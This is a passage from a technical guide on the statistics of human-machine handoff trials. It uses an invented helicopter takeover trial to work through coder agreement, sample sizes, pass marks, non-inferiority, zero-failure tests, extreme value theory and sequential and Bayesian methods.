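A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With so few errors, the estimate is rough, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

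Switching to a statistic that gives a higher score than kappa can hide disagreement about errors. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat a low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox, and recommend the B-statistic, which stays closer to the raw agreement. AC1 behaves similarly and would be 0.95 here. But in one of their examples, two raters each put five of 100 cases in the rare category and never choose the same ones, so they agree only on the other 90. Kappa is −0.05, while the B-statistic and AC1 are both about 0.89. If the rare category were errors, the raters would not have agreed on a single one, so a high score would be badly misleading.

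Positive agreement is a more informative addition. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) recommends considering it when the outcome of interest is rare. It is twice the number of shared errors divided by the sum of both coders' totals, or 16/28, which is 57%. The coders can recognise clean takeovers, for which the equivalent figure is 98%, but they don't yet share a definition of an error.

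The evaluators should then take these steps:

1. **Keep the original codes** and publish all four counts, so that later corrections don't hide the disagreement.
2. **Sort the 12 disagreements by type.** Suppose seven concern pilots who left the height hold on briefly and then noticed. One coder marked these as errors and the other didn't, so the rule needs to say how long is too long.
3. **Rewrite the unclear rules and code all 288 takeovers again**, preferably with new coders who don't remember the first round.
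4. **Have a third person settle what remains**, without knowing which coder gave which answer.
5. **Recheck some of the 268 takeovers that both coders called clean.** If every mark is a real error and the coders miss errors independently, they have both missed about 6 × 6 / 8, or four or five. The true number could be higher, because an error that is hard for one coder to spot is probably hard for the other.

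Rewriting the rules can help a lot, though the gain is easy to overstate. Naujoks and colleagues first had five raters score 45 videos using five severity categories. The average kappa was 0.51 after they excluded one inaccurate rater. They then clarified the definitions, and two of the raters scored the same videos again and reached 0.88, though familiarity with the videos may have contributed. Three new raters scoring 66 new takeovers reached 0.67, which is a better guide to what a fresh team can expect. The study's kappa gives partial credit for near agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.55 here. Naujoks and colleagues recommend reaching more than 0.6 before the real rating begins.

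Until the coders agree more often, the trial can't support a precise error rate. Counting only the 8 takeovers that both coders marked as errors gives 2.8%, and counting all 20 that at least one coder marked gives 6.9%. If the requirement were an error rate in the trial of no more than 5%, the helicopter would pass on either coder's count but fail if every marked error were real.

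## Choosing sample sizes and pass marks

Coders marked errors in only about one in 20 takeovers in the invented helicopter trial. Response latency, probe accuracy and control-input scores are easier to work with, because nearly every takeover scored for them yields a usable number. A few dozen operators may therefore be enough for these measures, depending on the smallest difference that matters and how much the operators vary.

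### How many pilots a comparison needs

Suppose the programme builds a second ground station with a new takeover display. Twenty-four pilots each perform six takeovers at the old station and six at the new one, with half starting at the new one. For each pilot, the evaluators subtract the average latency at the new station from the average at the old one. If the 24 differences average 0.5 seconds, the new station looks faster, though chance can also produce a gap.

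A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if two equally good stations would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that the trial finds a significant difference when the true difference is a given size. That size is called the effect size, and statisticians often express it in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. If the pilots' differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, a true advantage of 0.4 seconds is an effect size of 0.5.

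For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test, a paired comparison needs roughly 7.85/*d*² + 2 pilots, where *d* is the effect size. (The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power.) *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* lists the exact numbers:

| Effect size | In the invented comparison | Pilots needed |
|---|---|---|
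| 0.4 | 0.32 s | 52 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 s | 34 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 s | 24 |

With 24 pilots, the trial would miss a true advantage of 0.3 seconds more than half the time. If each pilot used only one station, differences in the pilots' general speed would no longer cancel out, so detecting a difference of half a standard deviation (now of the latencies themselves) would take about 130 pilots.

The 80% power level is only a convention, and Lakens argues in *Sample Size Justification* that it lacks a solid justification. It leaves a one in five chance of missing a real difference. A programme that would field the new display unless the trial found a problem may want 90% power, which requires 44 pilots if the difference to be detected is half a standard deviation.

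### Choosing the difference to look for

Evaluators should first decide the smallest difference that matters to the mission, in seconds or metres. At 40 metres per second, a difference of 0.4 seconds is 16 metres of flight, which experts can compare with the distance to a power line. In its 2013 memo *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) likewise tells testers to base effect sizes on what is relevant to the people who will fight with the system.

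Effect sizes from earlier research are a poor basis for choosing a sample size. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) analysed a large word-recognition experiment in which a hint sped up responses by about 16 milliseconds. The effect size was 0.19 when they averaged each person's responses over 20 words and 0.87 when they averaged over 420, because averaging over more words removes more noise. Published effects also tend to be too large. In the invented comparison, a result from 24 pilots is significant only if the observed difference is at least 0.34 seconds. If the true difference were 0.2 seconds, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 70%.

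The sample size calculation also needs an estimate of the standard deviation. DOT&E suggests basing it on older systems, simulation and engineering judgement. A small rehearsal is a weak source on its own. If ten pilots tried both stations and their differences had a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.55 and 1.46 seconds. Detecting an average difference of 0.4 seconds would then take between about 17 and 107 pilots.

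Sometimes only 24 qualified pilots exist. Lakens recommends that researchers with a fixed sample report the smallest difference it can detect at several levels of statistical power. With 24 pilots, that difference is 0.48 seconds at 80% power, 0.55 at 90% and 0.62 at 95%. If a difference of 0.3 seconds could determine whether the helicopter clears the power line, the programme's managers know before spending the money that the trial probably won't show whether such a difference exists.

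The plan also needs spare pilots. In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, 24 drivers performed 432 takeovers, but only 356 of these, from 22 drivers, had both the eye-tracking and the driving data needed to analyze performance. If a trial loses pilots at the same rate as that study lost drivers, it should recruit 38 to get usable data from 34.

### Why more takeovers don't replace more pilots

When pilots are scarce, having each one perform more takeovers helps less than the number of takeovers suggests, because a slow pilot tends to be slow every time.

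For an overall average at one station, the design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

*m* is the number of takeovers per pilot, and *r* is the correlation between takeovers by the same pilot. An *r* of 0.10 means lasting differences between pilots account for 10% of the variation. Dividing the total number of takeovers by the design effect gives the number of independent takeovers, each by a different pilot, that would provide the same information.

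| Correlation (*r*) | Design effect with 12 takeovers each | What 288 takeovers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 186 |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 137 |
| 0.30 | 4.30 | 67 |

The bottom row may be the most realistic for latency. In the reaction-time experiments that *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* reanalyses, the correlation *r* was between about 0.1 and 0.5. But those participants repeated the same simple task, and a script with varied takeovers should make each pilot's latencies vary more and lower *r*. For awareness, Tan and Zhang's driver data suggest a value between 0.13 and 0.21.

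A pilot's takeovers provide no more information than 1/*r* independent ones, however many the pilot performs. If *r* is 0.10, the limit is ten. Doubling the takeovers to 24 per pilot would raise the trial's effective sample size from 137 to 175, while doubling the number of pilots would raise it to 274.

Comparing two stations is different, because a pilot who is slow at both adds nothing to the difference between them. What limits the comparison is that the new display may help some pilots more than others. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, gives the standard error of the average difference, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth:

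standard error = √(*σ*ₚ²/*P* + 2*σ*ₜ²/(*P* × *T*))

*P* is the number of pilots and *T* the number of takeovers per pilot at each station. *σ*ₚ is the standard deviation of the display's true benefit from pilot to pilot, and *σ*ₜ is that of one pilot's latencies from takeover to takeover. More takeovers shrink only the second term, but more pilots shrink both. With *σ*ₚ at 0.6 seconds and *σ*ₜ at 0.92, the invented comparison could detect these differences with 80% power:

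| Pilots | Takeovers at each station | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 0.48 s |
| 24 | 12 | 0.42 s |
| 24 | Unlimited | 0.36 s |
| 48 | 6 | 0.33 s |

Miller checked the idea on real data by drawing small simulated experiments from eight large sets of reaction times. For 14 of 19 effects, power was higher with many people and few trials each. In one case, 10 people with 20 trials per condition detected the effect 11.5% of the time, while 20 people with 10 trials detected it 57.8% of the time. The one effect that was easier to detect with few people and many trials hardly appeared until people had done about 100 trials.

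Most of those experiments involved reading or hearing words, where adding a person takes little more than the extra minutes of testing. An extra helicopter pilot also needs a training day and a 40-minute quiet flight before the first takeover. Six takeovers per station is therefore a reasonable compromise, even though a trial with twice the pilots and half the takeovers would have more power.

### Mixed-effects models and learning

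Averaging each pilot's takeovers into one number per station is simple and often good enough. But it discards the order of the takeovers, and it gives a pilot with two usable takeovers the same weight as one with six. A mixed-effects model uses every takeover and still recognises which ones came from the same pilot. For the invented comparison, it would split the logarithm of each latency into these parts:

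- an average for all pilots at the old station
- the effect of the new station
- the effect of practice
- the pilot's own general speed
- the pilot's own departure from the average effect of the new station
- the difficulty of the scripted event
- whatever is left over.

The logarithm keeps a few very slow responses from dominating the result. (Pilots who never respond have censored latencies, which need a version of the model that can handle them.)

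The fifth part, how much the display's effect varies between pilots, is easy to leave out. *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* included each driver as a random effect, which corrects for baseline differences such as some drivers being slower in general. But if the new display helps some pilots and hinders others, a model with only this correction counts six takeovers by one pilot as six separate pieces of evidence about the display, and makes the result look more certain than it is.

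Standard formulas for power don't cover a model like this, so Brysbaert and Stevens recommend simulation. The evaluators assume a true difference and realistic amounts of variation, simulate a few hundred trials, and fit the model to each. The share of trials with a significant difference is the estimated power. The simulation can include lost takeovers and uneven numbers of pilots. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* advises reporting every value used in the simulation, because underestimating the variation can make a small trial look adequate.

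Practice can change how much a display helps, as well as the average speed. A clearer takeover message may save a second the first time and almost nothing by the sixth. Miller found such changes in the reaction-time data, where one large effect had shrunk by about half after 100 trials. Starting half the pilots at each station stops practice from favouring either one, but the average over six takeovers still describes fairly practised pilots. The model can include a term for this change in benefit, but detecting it takes many more people, about 75 for an effect size of 0.5 in the simplest design.

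Surprise is harder still to study, because a takeover can fully surprise each pilot only once. Comparing the stations on first takeovers therefore leaves 12 pilots in each group, enough to detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. *Highly automated driving* avoided the effects of practice by giving each of 113 drivers a single critical takeover. This is realistic, since critical takeovers should be rare in service, but few military programmes could find 113 qualified pilots.

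### Where pass marks come from

A comparison shows which station is better, but a requirement needs a pass mark. There are at least three places to get one.

| Source | Invented pass mark | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard's time budget | The pilot's stick takes effect within 6 seconds of the request | Applies only to hazards that leave the same amount of time |
| Manual control | Tracking error is at most 20% above that of the same pilots flying manually | Pilots may fly the manoeuvre badly by hand too |
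| A fielded system | Probe accuracy is at most 0.05 below that at the station now in service | The station in service may be poor |

The time budget is the best basis for the latency pass mark because it comes from what will happen to the helicopter. If an expert needs the last 2 seconds of the 8-second budget to begin a turn that will clear the power line, the stick must take effect within the first 6 seconds.

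Physics does not determine how many questions a pilot should answer correctly, so the pass mark for awareness usually has to be based on human performance. The Department of Defense recommends established standards of operator proficiency as baselines for autonomous systems, but warns that they may not exist or may not be relevant. A fielded system is a convenient baseline if the same pilots can use both it and the new system. But matching a fielded system may not be enough, because a new station that was only as good as the Predator B consoles in service at Nogales could still let a pilot cut off the fuel.

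A system should also need evidence to pass. Where a system must meet a threshold, DOT&E's memo says testers must assume that it is failing unless its performance is significantly better than the threshold, so an average just inside the limit is not enough. The memo also warns against sizing a whole operational test around one overall average, because such a test can pass a system that works well by day and badly at night. If darkness or a slow radio link might affect performance, the trial needs enough takeovers in each condition to detect the difference.

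### Setting latency limits on a percentile

A latency requirement should limit a high percentile of takeover times, such as the 95th, because the mean can be low even when some takeovers are very slow. The 95th percentile is the time that 95% of takeovers don't exceed.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports 540 simulated takeovers in which drivers regained control an average of 3.89 seconds after pressing the takeover button, with a standard deviation of 2.81 seconds. The slowest took 21.20 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, a time that long would almost never occur.

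In an invented example, two stations have almost the same mean latency, measured until the stick takes effect, but one has a much longer tail:

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0 s | 2.6 s |
| Mean | 3.1 s | 3.0 s |
| 95th percentile | 4.2 s | 6.4 s |
| Takeovers slower than 6 s | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 16 |

Station B has the better median and mean, but it fails a requirement that 95% of takeovers take no more than 6 seconds.

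Percentiles are harder to estimate than means. With 24 surprised takeovers, the estimate of the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two pilots. There is a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) that all 24 pilots are faster than the true 95th percentile, in which case the trial would make the system look faster than it is. Fitting a curve to all the latencies gives a steadier estimate, but only if the curve has the right shape in the tail, where there are hardly any data to check it. Counting the takeovers that exceed the limit avoids that assumption, but it needs a larger sample, as does any test of a rare failure.

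### When "no significant difference" proves nothing

A cheaper station may only have to be about as good as the old one. Suppose 24 pilots are on average 0.1 seconds slower at the new station, and the difference is not significant. This doesn't show that the stations are equally fast, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 0.24 seconds faster to 0.44 seconds slower. Treating "not significant" as a pass also makes smaller trials easier to pass, as it does with awareness recovery times.

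A non-inferiority test asks for evidence that the new station is not worse by more than a stated margin. If the margin is 0.4 seconds, the whole interval has to lie below 0.4 seconds slower. The same average difference leads to different conclusions in trials of different sizes:

| Pilots | 95% interval for the extra latency | Significantly slower? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −0.24 to 0.44 s | No | Not shown |
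| 100 | −0.06 to 0.26 s | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.02 to 0.18 s | Yes | Yes |

With 400 pilots, the new station is almost certainly slower, but by too little to matter.

If the two stations are truly equal, a trial needs 34 pilots to show non-inferiority with a margin of half a standard deviation at 80% power. If the new station is 0.1 seconds slower, the trial needs about 58, because the true difference is closer to the margin. Tighter margins need larger samples. Showing that a paired difference is within 0.2 standard deviations in both directions takes 215 people.

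The margin should be based on the time the helicopter can spare and measured from a fixed reference. If each new station may instead be 0.4 seconds slower than the last, three replacements could add 1.2 seconds of latency even though each one passed.

### Combining the measures

Programme managers often want one score, but an average of latency, awareness, control-input quality and errors would let a fast response offset a dangerous turn. The rating scale by Naujoks and colleagues avoids this because the worst event determines the range of the score. For example, a takeover that endangers someone scores 7 to 9 on a scale where 10 is the worst, however smooth the steering was. A military trial could use the same principle with its own limits.

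Another approach is to require the system to pass on all four measures. Speed then can't make up for poor results on the other measures, but a good system can easily fail. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a system that truly meets all four standards passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising that to 80% requires about 95% power on each test, which means about 53 pilots instead of 34 for paired differences of half a standard deviation. The loss of power is usually smaller in practice, because a pilot who does well on one measure often does well on others.

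A trial that accepts success on any one of several measures needs a stricter significance level for each. With four independent measures tested at the 5% level, two identical stations have a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of showing at least one significant difference. A trial that requires success on every measure doesn't need a stricter level, because a system that is bad on one measure can pass only if the test of that measure gives a false positive.

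In the invented trial, no single takeover yields both awareness answers and control-input scores, so an all-four rule can't apply to individual takeovers. The results have to be combined at the level of the whole trial. A workable rule for comparing the stations is that the new one must be better on a named primary measure and non-inferior on the others. Minimum separation from the hazard is a good candidate for the primary measure, because late responses and clumsy turns both reduce it. A limit on bank angle would stop pilots from gaining separation by swerving violently.

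### Writing the plan first

Preregistration means making a dated record of the hypotheses, measures and analysis before collecting the data. Without it, evaluators can, even unintentionally, pick the thresholds, scoring windows and exclusions that favour the new station. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* cites a demonstration that such freedom can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to more than 30%.

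Defence testers already do something similar. DOT&E's *STAT Guidance 3.0* calls for complete test designs and for analysis plans that support the power calculations, all before the operational test. For a handoff trial, the plan should also state:

- the primary measure, with its start point, end point and scoring window
- the pass mark or non-inferiority margin, and where it came from
- the number of pilots, and the variation that the power calculation assumed
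- which takeovers the evaluators will exclude, and how they will treat safety pilots' interventions
- the model, including its terms for pilots and practice
- the rule for combining the measures.

A classified programme can file the plan with an independent test office instead of publishing it. The evaluators can still change the plan if something breaks, such as an eye tracker failing on the second day, but they should record the change and the reason before anyone compares the results from the two stations.

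## Testing for failures that are rare

Suppose the pilots in the invented helicopter trial made other errors but gained effective control within the 8-second time budget in all 288 takeovers, so no transfer failed. The programme's managers still couldn't report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of takeovers fail, because even on generous assumptions that claim requires 299 takeovers without a failure.

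### The zero-failure test

If every takeover fails with probability *p*, and one takeover has no bearing on the next, the chance that *n* takeovers all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system that fails exactly as often as the limit allows should have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the number of takeovers, which evaluators round up:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

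| Failure rate to rule out | Takeovers needed, all successful | True failure rate that gives an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 0.38% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.075% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.0075% |

Systems well within the limit often fail this test. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit. A helicopter with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of a 1% limit, passes the 299-takeover test only 55% of the time (0.998²⁹⁹).

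Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer. Each of these plans rules out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Failures allowed | Takeovers needed | Chance that a system with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The evaluators have to choose a plan before the trial. If they start with 299 takeovers, see one failure and then extend the trial to 473, a system with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

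A trial comparing the failure rates of two station designs needs about 2,300 independent takeovers per design to distinguish a 2% rate from a 1% rate with 80% power. If 24 pilots used both stations, each pilot would have to perform about 96 takeovers per station. Most programmes will have to compare stations on latency or separation instead.

### What 288 successes can show

After the trial, the same formula can be used in reverse to bound the failure rate. With no failures in *n* takeovers, the upper 95% bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 1.03% for 288 takeovers. Surgeons have the same problem with new operations, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that they use a shortcut the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of *n* patients has had a complication, the upper 95% bound on the complication rate is about 3/*n*.

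When a trial records one or more failures, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many or fewer falls to 5%. One failure in 288 would give a bound of 1.6%, and two would give 2.2%. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after zero failures would be 1.3%. Evaluators should therefore state in the trial report whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided.

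All these figures assume 288 independent takeovers, but the trial had 24 pilots who each performed 12. Survey statisticians account for such clustering by dividing the sample size by the design effect before calculating the bound. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) proposes a modified interval of this kind.

Evaluators normally estimate the design effect from the results, but they can't do this when there are no failures. If five takeovers had failed, they could check whether one pilot was responsible for all five. With no failures, they can't tell whether failures would occur at random across pilots or repeatedly with a few of them. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) note in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* that with zero events the estimated variance is zero and the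 effective sample size is undefined. Under their standard, analysts then use the actual sample size and a reviewer examines the estimate. In a handoff trial, using the actual sample size would mean reporting the lowest upper bound on the failure rate, because it treats repeated takeovers by the same pilot as independent.

The evaluators therefore have to assume a correlation between takeovers by the same pilot:

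| Takeovers counted | Assumed correlation | Independent takeovers they are worth | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 288 | 0 | 288 | 1.0% |
| All 288 | 0.05 | 186 | 1.6% |
| All 288 | 0.10 | 137 | 2.2% |
| First, unannounced takeovers | Not needed | 24 | 11.7% |

The correlation between latencies gives some guidance on the correlation between failures. It can reach 0.30 or more, but rare failures correlate less than the latencies behind them. If the logarithms of the latencies are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.30, and 1% of takeovers are too slow, the correlation between failures is only about 0.05.

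The 14 errors the coder marked also suggest weak clustering. Nine pilots made them, and about 11 would have made at least one if the errors had been random. But 14 errors are too few to establish how strong the clustering is, and failures to notice a request may cluster more than these errors did.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied the same problem in safety-critical software. They found that in some scenarios a run without failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. Scattered failures are evidence that failures don't cluster, while an unbroken run of successes could also come from a system that works for a long time and then fails repeatedly. The equivalent in a handoff trial would be a kind of pilot who often fails but wasn't recruited.

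The bound of 11.7% for first takeovers needs no correction, because each takeover came from a different pilot. First takeovers are also the closest to those in service if real takeovers are rare and unexpected. The other 264 takeovers can't lower the bound, since a pilot can be fully surprised only once or twice.

### Testing hard conditions more often

A trial can learn more per takeover by running more of them in the conditions where failures are likely. Suppose that 5% of the helicopter's takeovers in service happen in hard conditions, such as at night over a slow radio link, and that 16% of those fail. The others fail 0.21% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 1.0%. With 300 independent takeovers, the trial could divide them in several ways:

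| Plan | Hard takeovers | Other takeovers | Expected failures | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as in service | 15 | 285 | 3 | 0.54 points |
| Half in hard conditions | 150 | 150 | 24 | 0.39 points |
| Best split | 89 | 211 | 15 | 0.36 points |

Standard errors are in percentage points. The best split makes the number of takeovers in each group proportional to that group's share of operations times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's failure rate. Sampling in the same proportions as in service would take about 680 takeovers to match the best split's precision. Evaluators won't know the failure rates in advance, but putting half the takeovers in hard conditions works nearly as well here.

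The evaluators must then weight the results. In the best split, about 5% of all takeovers fail, but that figure is not a useful estimate of the failure rate in service. The overall rate in service is 0.05 times the failure rate in hard conditions plus 0.95 times the rate in other conditions.

The gain depends on knowing how common the hard conditions are. If they make up 10% of operations instead of 5%, the true overall rate is 1.8%. A programme can get that share from flight records if it has them, but for a new helicopter the figure may be little more than a guess.

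Oversampling also does little to help a system pass a zero-failure test. Even if none of the 211 ordinary takeovers failed, the failure rate in ordinary conditions, which account for 95% of operations, could still be as high as 1.4%. Oversampling improves an estimate when there are failures to count, but ruling out failures in ordinary conditions still requires many ordinary takeovers.

### Estimating failures from near misses

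A takeover with 0.2 seconds to spare is more worrying than one with 4 seconds, but neither adds to a count of failures. Extreme value theory uses the difference by fitting a curve to the smallest margins in the data and extending it to zero, where a near miss becomes a failure. Hydrologists and insurers use the same mathematics to estimate the likelihood of events worse than any they have recorded.

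In the "peaks over threshold" version, the evaluators choose a margin *u* and keep only the takeovers that had less than *u* to spare. The chance that one of these has nothing to spare at all is

(1 + *ξu*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

where *σ* sets how far the margins typically fall below *u*, and *ξ* sets how quickly the tail dies away. (When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*u*/*σ*).) The "block maxima" version keeps the worst value from each block of data, such as each manoeuvre, and fits a related curve.

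Suppose 29 of the 288 takeovers had less than 2 seconds to spare, and their margins were on average 0.5 seconds below that threshold. Three tail shapes that fit this average give very different answers:

| Tail shape *ξ* | Chance that a near miss is a failure | Estimated failure rate for all takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 0.31% |

With 29 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is nearly 0.2, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these shapes. Even so, all three estimates are well below the 1.0% bound from counting failures. But they rely on the assumption that failures are extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses.

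Sometimes that assumption holds. Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, used a driving simulator in which 100 drivers overtook slower cars on two-lane roads. The drivers completed 1,287 passes, and nine ended in a head-on collision. They left the collisions out and fitted a block maxima model to 463 passes that finished less than 1.5 seconds from the oncoming car. The model predicted that 1.79% of such close passes would end in a collision, or 1.90% when they accounted for speeds, gaps and bends in the road, compared with an observed 1.91%.

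This is an impressive match, but with only nine collisions, the 95% interval around the observed figure runs from 0.9% to 3.6%. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018), in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, got 1.95% after adding the driver's gender to the model, but they used the same data, so their result doesn't independently confirm the first. They also estimated the risk of hitting the overtaken car at 0.33%. The observed rate was 0.40%, based on only two collisions.

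Peaks over threshold did less well on the same simulator data. Farah and Azevedo estimated a collision rate of 0.63% with a 0.25-second threshold and 0.05% with a 1.5-second threshold. The observed rate was 0.70%, which favored the 0.25-second threshold. A handoff trial with no failures gives researchers no observed rate to use in choosing a threshold.

The curves also transferred poorly to new conditions. In a second experiment, 100 other drivers met traffic with more varied speeds, and nine of their 562 passes ended in a collision. The simpler block maxima curve from the first experiment predicted 2.97 collisions, and the one that allowed for road and traffic conditions predicted 3.4. The corresponding peaks-over-threshold curves predicted 1.4 and 16.3. An estimate from the invented trial could be wrong by similar factors if the helicopter flew faster in service.

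Evaluators can test the fitted curve without observing any failures by checking whether it predicts the number of very close calls. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) did this with data from Waymo's driverless cars that included no confirmed crashes. The model predicted too many severe near misses and too few mild ones. Passing this check would make an extrapolation more credible, but only for failures that resemble the near misses.

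### Why near misses don't predict unnoticed requests

Late responses probably come from the same process as near misses. A pilot who gains control after 8.1 seconds has done much the same thing as one who takes 7.9 seconds, only slightly slower. If many takeovers finish at 7 seconds and a few at 7.5, it is reasonable to expect an occasional one at 8.5.

A pilot who never notices the takeover request differs from one who responds slowly. The pilot hasn't begun to respond, so the latency isn't the end of a smooth tail of slow responses. All the other takeovers may finish with 4 seconds to spare, without any sign that a pilot could miss the request.

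Suppose pilots fail to notice 0.5% of requests and respond too late to another 0.1%. A perfect analysis of the near misses would estimate a failure rate of 0.1%, when the true rate is 0.6%. The trial would probably not expose the mistake, since the pilots have a 24% chance of noticing all 288 requests, and a single miss would be easy to dismiss as a fluke. Counting is the only way to bound the rate of unnoticed requests, so that bound stays at 1.0% or more.

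Near misses can be a badly misleading guide to crashes. In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud used data from a study that recorded about 100 cars for a year. They fitted a curve to near-crashes in which a driver almost hit the car ahead. The curve predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 occurred. Only 29 of the 384 near-crashes had radar signals good enough to use, and all 29 happened at higher speeds, while all but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-start traffic.

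Farah and Azevedo suggest another reason their method worked and this one didn't. A driver who overtakes is paying attention and may misjudge the gap, so collisions and close passes have the same cause. But a driver who runs into the car ahead may be distracted and never try to avoid the crash.

The usual definition of a near-crash makes this worse. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) counts an event as a near-crash only if someone has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre and avoids the crash. If a distracted driver does nothing, either the event becomes a crash or someone else has to swerve.

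A handoff trial should apply extreme value theory only to takeovers in which the pilot noticed the request, and report unnoticed requests as a separate count. Gaze and voice records can help identify requests that were nearly missed. A pilot who looks at the message after 5 seconds, or asks "what was that tone?", has come close to missing the request even if the takeover ends with time to spare.

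### Stopping early

A sequential test lets evaluators check results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough, so a bad system fails the test quickly. If 5% of takeovers fail, the first failure comes at the 20th takeover on average, and a zero-failure test can end there.

To limit the risk of passing a system with a 1% failure rate to 5%, a test must include at least 299 takeovers before any system can pass, even one that has not failed. A system with a 1% failure rate has more than a 5% chance of completing 298 takeovers without a failure.

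Sequential testing allows a good system to recover from a failure without breaking the test's rules. One method keeps a score that starts at 1 and compares a hoped-for failure rate of 0.2% with the limit of 1%. Each success multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The system passes if the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1% or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluators check it.

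Under this rule, the helicopter passes after 373 takeovers with no failures, and each failure adds about 200 to that number. The fixed plans need 299 takeovers with no failures and 473 with one, so the option to keep testing adds about 75 to 100 takeovers. The rule still assumes that takeovers are independent, and clustering would be a bigger problem if the trial stopped after the first few pilots.

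Robotics researchers have tested sequential methods on physical robots. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced STEP, a test that compares the success rates of two robot control policies and stops as soon as the difference is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared sequential methods on a set of hardware tasks. Those that used only success or failure needed a total of 376 to 426 trials per policy, while those that scored partial progress needed 260 to 286. Each policy had at most 50 trials per task, so these tests could detect only large differences. Sequential methods would probably save far fewer trials when testing handoffs for a 1% failure rate, but measuring more than success or failure would still help.

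### Using earlier evidence

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends sequential testing and Bayesian statistics. In a Bayesian analysis, evaluators start with a prior, which describes how likely they think each failure rate is based on what they already know, and update it as results arrive.

When a trial records no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate depends heavily on the prior. For 288 successes, the bound is 1.0% under a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, and 0.7% under the Jeffreys prior, though both are standard priors that supposedly assume very little. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn about such conflicts and argue that analysts should put their real knowledge into the prior.

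Few evaluators could justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the most pessimistic of them. For a 1% limit, this prior puts 80% of the belief at exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. After *n* successes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is

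0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% confidence after 173 successes instead of 299. An assessor who started at only 50% confidence would need 326, so a weak prior can make the test longer. The reduction comes entirely from the 80% starting confidence, so it isn't valid unless the programme can defend that figure with evidence.

Salako and Zhao add that assessors who start with too little confidence may find testing futile. Once they allow that results may be correlated, even a long run of successes eventually makes them less confident.

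Earlier trials are the obvious source of prior evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. For systems that move to a new environment, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a compromise that counts earlier failure-free operation at a reduced weight. If the helicopter's pilots had completed 200 successful takeovers over easier terrain, and the evaluators counted each as half a takeover, the bound would fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, though someone would still have to justify that weight.

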